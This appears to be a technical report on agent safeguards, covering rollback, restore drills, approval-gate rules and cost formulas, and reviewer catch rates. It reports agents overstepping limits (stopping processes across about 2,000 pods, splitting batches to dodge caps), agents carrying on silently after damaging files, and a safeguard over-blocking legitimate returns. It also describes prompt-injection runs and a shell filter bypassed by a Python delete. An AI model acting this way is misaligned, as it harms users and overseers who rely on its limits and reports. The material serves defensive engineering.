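The state to restore may include the agent's memory. Suppose the agent notes in its long-term memory that a client has left, then deletes the client's folder. If someone restores only the folder, the agent may read its note the next day and delete the folder again. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says that a complete rollback must remove or mark the abandoned steps in the session history and undo any memory writes that the agent had not committed.

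Some of this state may be on the server that runs the model, which can save time by keeping intermediate results, called KV state, from text it has already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that KV state left over from abandoned work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. The problem should mostly affect services that keep KV state between turns. To test for it, a team can restore the earlier state, give the agent a related task once in the same session and once in a new one, and compare what it does. The agent still needs a note about the rollback, as in Planarian, even when the abandoned steps are gone.

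#### Links, permissions and identifiers

A restored file can have the right contents and still be hard to find, or open to the wrong people. What survives depends on the product and the restore method, so these are things to check in each drill:

| What the item may lose | Why it matters | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Its identifier | Other records may still use the old one | Compare the identifier before and after |
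| Links to it | A link in an email or another document may no longer work | Open links saved before the deletion |
| Its permissions | People may lose access, or gain access they shouldn't have | Try to open it as someone who had access and as someone who didn't |
| Its history and comments | The reason for an earlier decision may be missing | Look for a known comment and an old version |

Tests need to check whether restoring a file has given anyone access they didn't have before, or removed access they did have. If a restore tool gives a salary spreadsheet the default permissions of the folder it lands in, everyone who can open the folder may be able to read it. Restoring the file would then cause a disclosure that can't be reversed. The mistake may also go unreported, because people who gain access are less likely to complain than people who lose it.

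Identifiers can cause a problem even when the restore tool saved them. SQLite normally gives a new row a number one higher than the largest in use. Suppose an agent deletes customer 812, the newest in the table, and a colleague then adds a customer, who also becomes number 812. The restore tool can't put the old customer back under that number. If it lets the database choose a new one, the old customer's invoices still refer to 812 and now belong to the new customer. According to SQLite's documentation, AUTOINCREMENT prevents the reuse of old numbers but adds some work to each insertion. A soft delete also avoids the problem, because the old row stays in the table.

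#### How many drills to run

Passing one drill is weak evidence that an undo will work in situations the drill didn't include. Suppose an undo fails in one of every 20 situations the agent meets. If a team runs drills on ten situations picked at random, all ten will pass about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. The team would need 59 drills to bring the chance of missing the fault below 5%.

Few teams will run 59 drills by hand, but they can choose situations likely to cause trouble, such as an empty folder, a very large one, a duplicate name or a merge in progress. A script can run many of these. When Sah and colleagues tested undo steps on 300 new tasks, checking each step from 20 varied starting states instead of 2 cut the observed rate of false passes from 16.8% to zero. The stricter check also rejected more undo steps that would have worked. For a team deciding whether to remove an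 approval, a false pass is usually worse than rejecting an undo step that works.

A drill's result applies only to the system as it was that day. Waghmare and Sufi recorded the exact version of every browser and tool they tested, because an update could change the outcome. A team should repeat the drill after any change to the tool, the storage, the agent's permissions or the automations connected to the data. It should also run the drill on a schedule, because a provider can change its service without notice.

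## Setting the new tier and the approval rule

A passed drill shows that a team can restore what an agent's call changes. The team still has to decide which calls may skip approval and write that decision as a rule the gateway can apply. Some of the rule's conditions stay the same for months, while others, such as who can open a folder, may change between calls.

### The order of the decision

Suppose an agent archives finished projects by moving client folders to the trash, and every move currently waits for approval. A reviewer can work out the new tier in this order:

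1. Confirm that the capture or hold takes effect before the call does. Here, the tool may have to save the files' sharing permissions first.
2. Check that the undo window in the live retention setting is long enough.
3. Go through the traced dependents and look for any that the restore doesn't reach.
4. Work out who outside the team could see the change, or act on it, before someone undoes it.
5. Check that the restore drill passed with the agent's own credentials and that nothing relevant has changed since.
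6. Assign the tier of the worst effect that remains.

The last step matters when most of a call is easy to undo. If the files come back exactly, but a client opened a dead link in the meantime, the dead link decides the tier. The reviewer can often narrow the proposal instead of refusing it, in this case to folders that nobody outside the company can open. The gateway then applies the narrower rule to each call:

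```
tier_for(call):
    if call.tool is not "move_to_trash":             return its usual tier
    files = every file under call.path
    if an outsider can open any of the files:        return APPROVE
    if any file is a contract or a tax record:       return APPROVE
    if the trash keeps files for less than 7 days:   return APPROVE
    if the drill or dependency trace is out of date: return APPROVE
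    if files already moved + count(files) > 70:      return APPROVE
    if saving the files' permissions fails:          return APPROVE
    return NOTIFY
```

Whether a call needs approval depends on its arguments. A call that moves a folder of 12 internal drafts goes ahead with a notice, but a call to the same tool needs approval if it moves the folder that holds every client's files. A call should also need approval if the check times out or returns an error.

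Although the capture comes first in the review, the code runs it last because it takes the most time and should record the files as they are just before the move. The gateway should also give the tool the exact list of files it checked, because a tool that looked up the folder again could move a contract that someone had just added. Waghmare and Sufi require the audit record of each such decision to include a reference to the saved copy, so whoever finds a mistake can go straight to that copy.

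When a condition fails, the approval request should show which one. A reviewer who reads "the trash now keeps files for 2 days" can correct the setting, whereas an unexplained prompt looks like all the others. A storage fault could send every call back to approval at once, which is a good reason to monitor the length of the approval queue, as AWS advises. Conditions can also fail after a call has run, for example if someone shortens the retention period for files already in the trash. It is then too late for approval to help, so the system should warn the files' owners while they can still restore them.

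Someone must also decide what happens to a held message if nobody looks at it. tianpan.co's *The Expensive-to-Undo Tool Taxonomy* suggests running such actions automatically and telling the user that they will take effect in a few minutes unless cancelled. That treats silence as consent, which isn't enough for an email to a client, because releasing it is still R4. A person can still save time by reading the outbox once an hour and releasing twenty messages together.

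### When a review costs more than it saves

Approval is worth paying for if it prevents more loss than it costs. Let *p* be the share of calls that are mistakes, *k* the share of those mistakes that a reviewer catches, *c* the cost of one review, and *L* the residual loss, which is the average cost of a mistaken call after recovery. With the gate, the average cost of a call is the review plus the loss from mistakes that the reviewer misses:

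*c* + *p*(1 − *k*)*L*

Without the gate, it is *pL*. Dropping the gate is cheaper if *pL* < *c* + *p*(1 − *k*)*L*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *k*)*L* from both sides leaves *pkL* < *c*, so the team should drop the gate only if

*L* < *c*/(*pk*)

Suppose that 0.5% of calls are mistakes, a reviewer catches 80% of them, and a review costs $1. The threshold is $1/(0.005 × 0.8), or $250. If a recovered mistake costs $50 in staff time and an unrecovered one costs $20,000, the residual loss stays below $250 if at most about 1% of mistakes go unrecovered.

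The earlier estimates for two undo windows fall on either side of that limit:

| Undo window | Mistakes not recovered | Residual loss | 10,000 calls with the gate | 10,000 calls without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 17% | $3,442 | $44,400 | $172,100 |
| 7 days | 0.1% | $70 | $10,700 | $3,500 |

The gate should stay if the window is 48 hours, but it can be dropped if the window is 7 days. With the 48-hour window, dropping the gate would save money only if a review cost nearly $14 or more.

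The formula leaves out the cost of checking after the call. If people spend 10 cents' worth of time per call reading notices, removing the gate saves only 90 cents, and the threshold falls to $225. The formula also uses one average loss for every mistake, so contracts and tax records need a separate calculation or, as in the pseudocode, a separate line.

#### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate may be far too high. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the test software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects, and Anthropic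 was promoting an automated alternative, but these facts probably don't explain a catch rate this low.

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the threshold in the example rises from $250 to about $1,470. At 5% it reaches $4,000, and even the 48-hour window meets the condition for dropping the gate. But a weak reviewer is a bad reason to lower the tier. The formula only compares keeping the gate with dropping it, and here the expected loss is about $17 per call either way. A team should therefore also limit the expected loss per call, *pL*. If a call exceeds the limit, the team can lengthen the window, improve the review or take the tool away from the agent.

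A team can measure its own catch rate in much the same way, by adding known bad requests to the approval queue and making sure that approving them has no effect. Estimating the mistake rate takes longer. If 0.5% of calls are mistakes, a team that checks 600 calls still has about a 5% chance of finding none.

### When one mistake affects 10,000 records

The cost rule uses averages, which can mislead when mistakes happen together. For example, an agent asked to archive customers who have been inactive for a year might read the wrong date column and repeat that mistake across 10,000 records.

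If each record had its own 0.5% chance of a mistake, a batch of 10,000 would contain about 50 mistakes, which would cost about $3,500 at $70 each. If the whole batch depends on one rule that has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the average is still 50 mistakes, but one batch in 200 would contain 10,000 mistakes, costing $700,000, and the rest would contain none. The $700,000 may be too low, because the $70 figure assumes that people recover 99.9% of mistakes. If the restore tool has a fault, or nobody notices the mistakes before the purge, all 10,000 records may be lost.

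The formula also undervalues the gate here, because a reviewer who spots the wrong date on the third record can stop the remaining 9,997 changes. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of mistakes would have about a 95% chance of stopping the agent within 20 prompts if each prompt were an independent chance to notice the error. The actual chance is probably lower, because someone who has misread the rule once is likely to misread it again.

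It makes more sense for the agent to ask once for the whole batch, showing the selection rule, the number of records and a sample, than to send ten thousand prompts. The cost formula can help set the size at which a batch needs approval. If a careful batch review costs $20 and catches 80% of wrong rules, the threshold for the whole batch is 20/(0.005 × 0.8), or $5,000. At $70 per record, that is about 71 records, so the pseudocode sets the limit at 70.

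The cap has to cover the whole task, because an agent can get around a per-call cap by splitting 10,000 records into 200 calls of 50. Preferably, it should cover a full day's work by every agent with the same instructions, since they may all make the same mistake. The gateway should reserve part of the cap for each call before running it. Otherwise, two agents that both see a count of 65 could each move another five files and together exceed the cap.

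A rate limit gives people and automatic checks time to react, but it doesn't replace a cap on the total. An agent limited to 70 records an hour could still damage about 1,700 if nobody stops it for 24 hours.

Anthropic describes a long session from its own use of Claude Code in which the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. A numerical cap could also have stopped them, without any judgment about what the user wanted.

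Counting can't catch a harmful combination of different actions, like the leak that Cordon is designed to stop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a review screen that shows what the pending action would complete together with the earlier ones. Reviewers who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than those who read a log of the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

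### POLAR's weakest-step score

*POLAR* uses a numerical threshold instead of the pseudocode's list of conditions. When a recovery takes several steps, the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. The system refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if there is no complete sequence. For example, if the steps score 1, 0.99 and 0.81, the sequence scores 0.81 and the call may run.

Using the weakest step follows the same logic as assigning the tier of the worst remaining effect. But it doesn't account for the number of steps, so five steps at 0.9 still score 0.9. If those scores were independent chances of success, all five steps would work only 59% of the time. The weights actually express the confidence of the person who wrote the rules. The system doesn't run the sequence before it approves a call, so a high score doesn't show that the recovery will work.

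The researchers tested the system with six models on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They ran 150 attempts for each combination of model, domain and safety method. Compared with no safeguard, the system improved average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains, of 0.11 to 0.18 points, were for four of the weaker models on the airline tasks. Stronger models often did worse with the system than with no safeguard. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower in all three domains, and GPT-OSS-120B's reward on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

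The losses on the shop tasks may have come from blocking legitimate requests. In these tasks, the system most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are often entitled to request. The agent cannot complete such a task if the system refuses the call.

It is also unclear whether the reversibility analysis produced the gains. In one test, the researchers made the rules so strict that the system refused nearly every change to an airline booking. Reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 under the full rules. The two results came from separate runs and their margins of error overlap, but the test provides no evidence that working out a recovery path was better than refusing.

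Task reward doesn't measure prevented harm, and the researchers had no independent labels showing which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have caused harm. A team with an approval gate could send low-scoring calls to a person instead of refusing them. *POLAR* includes a similar option of asking the user to confirm, but its records are too inconsistent to compare that option with outright refusal. The team would also have to choose its own threshold. In a separate log of airline decisions, a possible recovery scored at least 0.80 in only 36.6% of cases, but at least 0.50 in all of them.

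### How many approvals recoverability removes

This engineering is meant to reduce the number of approvals, but one study gives a discouraging estimate. Waghmare and Sufi counted how often different rules would have required approval in 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 949 of the runs, the agent read material containing instructions planted by a simulated attacker. The other 1,209 were benign.

Their session guard uses the five reversibility classes. Once an agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. The last column below covers the 29 successful attacks that they could link to a particular action.

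| Rule | Approval requests in benign runs | Approval requests in attacked runs | Attack actions sent for approval, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about high-severity calls only | 1,087 | 234 | 9 |
| Ask before every write | 1,895 | 744 | 18 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 765 | 29 |
| Session guard, with captured file appends allowed | 1,903 | 751 | 29 |

The session guard prompted for approval slightly more often on benign runs than the simple read/write rule, but it covered 11 more attacks. Covering those 11 depended on treating a web request as a possible way for data to leak.

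The last row shows a test of the idea behind reclassification. Waghmare and Sufi simulated saving a file's contents before an agent added text to it, and let the call run without approval if the copy met their conditions. This removed one of 1,904 approval requests from the benign runs, a negligible saving. It also removed 14 from runs where an attacker was trying to steer the agent, although the guard still required approval for all 29 attack actions.

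The result mostly reflects the tasks, since only 59 of the 12,076 recorded calls added text to a file, and only 15 of those met the conditions for capture. Capture would apply far more often to an agent that edits documents all day. The runs also came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the copies were simulated. Waghmare and Sufi kept counting after points where a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

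The study is therefore little help in estimating how much another team would save, but its method is easy to copy. Before building anything, a team can apply the proposed rule to last month's approval requests. If the rule would have removed 30 of 2,000 requests, the engineering is probably not worth the effort.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that many actions could move to lower tiers. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, while 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and agents that make many small calls carry more weight in the sample.

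At a rate of 0.8% per call, an agent that made 200 calls would have about an 80% chance of making at least one irreversible call, if such calls were evenly spread. Most long tasks would then still need a person's approval, but for one or two calls instead of 200.

The best figure for an actual reduction in approval prompts comes from sandboxes, which restrict the files and network connections an agent's commands can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox limits where damage can happen but doesn't undo it, so a team would need to add snapshots to make the files inside recoverable.

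### Rules that coding agents already use

Coding agents provide most of the working examples, because their users already keep old versions of files. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared the default rules for the built-in editing tools of six products, as they stood in spring 2026:

| Coding agent | Writing inside the project | Writing outside the project |
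|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Ask | Ask |
| Codex CLI | Allow | Refuse |
| OpenCode | Allow | Ask |
| Gemini CLI | Ask | Refuse |
| Cursor | Allow | Allow |
| VS Code Copilot | Ask | Refuse |

These rules don't cover shell commands, which can write to the same files. Most of the products filter those commands separately, but the filters match only the text of a command and can miss what the command does. For example, a filter that blocks the usual delete command may allow a short Python program that deletes the same file.

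In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans, replacing most prompts with an automated check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels. Read-only tools run without a check. So do edits inside the project, because people can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, goes to a second model, which can block it. In an early evaluation, this model missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the software returns control to a person.

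Anthropic's rule for project edits comes close to reclassifying them, but people can't always reverse an edit they can review. Git can show what changed since the last commit, but it can't restore work that nobody had committed or staged. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and 17% of those with a known outcome involved a partial loss, such as uncommitted work. A team that copies Anthropic's rule should therefore take a snapshot or make a commit before the agent's first edit. Anthropic has since given the checking model the repository's status before commands that could discard uncommitted changes.

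Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that moves approval to the end of the task. It keeps the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, and during the task it asks only about access to sensitive files. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than Claude Code, Copilot or Gemini CLI, and agents still succeeded 99% of the time. In 11 other tasks, a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of these, and in the other three the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them.

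### Whether an undo makes people careless

Critics of lower tiers can argue that people take less care when they know they can undo a mistake, so the work of approving actions is replaced by the work of cleaning up after them.

There is some evidence that people take less care over permission requests when they feel protected. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Three of those interviewed said they paid less attention to permission requests when the agent worked in a controlled environment. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's permission questions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in such an environment. That may be sensible, since mistakes there do less harm, but it becomes a problem if the sandbox or backup protects less than people think.

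The evidence about clean-up is stronger. In Zhong and colleagues' reports with a known outcome, 31% of harms were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, leaving a person to find the damage. People are more likely to report a disaster than a mistake they fixed in a minute, so a typical recovery is probably easier than the ones in these reports.

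The usual reply is that requiring approval doesn't make people much more careful either, because they approve frequent prompts without reading them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence, but the testers who approved dangerous commands are stronger evidence. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. The researchers also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority ran because a person had explicitly approved them.

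People seem to pay more attention when a request is rarer and covers more. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that removing prompts for recoverable calls could improve how people review the remaining prompts.

Experienced users also appear to supervise differently. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of the agent's turns. But people most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction, so the increase isn't clear evidence that they were catching dangerous actions.

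The reply is convincing about frequent prompts, but it doesn't show that people stay careful once they have an undo. To test that, researchers would have to give only some people an undo and compare how closely the two groups supervise the same agent.

The cost example gives a rough idea of how much carelessness would cancel the saving from dropping the gate. With the 7-day window, dropping it cut the cost of 10,000 calls from $10,700 to $3,500. If people then gave the agent vaguer instructions and the number of mistakes tripled to 150, the cost would rise to about $10,500, almost as much as with the gate. If mistakes only doubled, but people noticed them more slowly and the share that nobody could recover rose from 0.1% to 1%, the cost would be about $25,000.

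Removing approval prompts may save the agent's user time but leave a colleague to spend an afternoon restoring files they own. A team can record the number of restores and the hours they take, and require approval again if either exceeds a limit set in advance. It can also keep sending a random 2% of the reclassified calls for careful approval to keep estimating the mistake rate.
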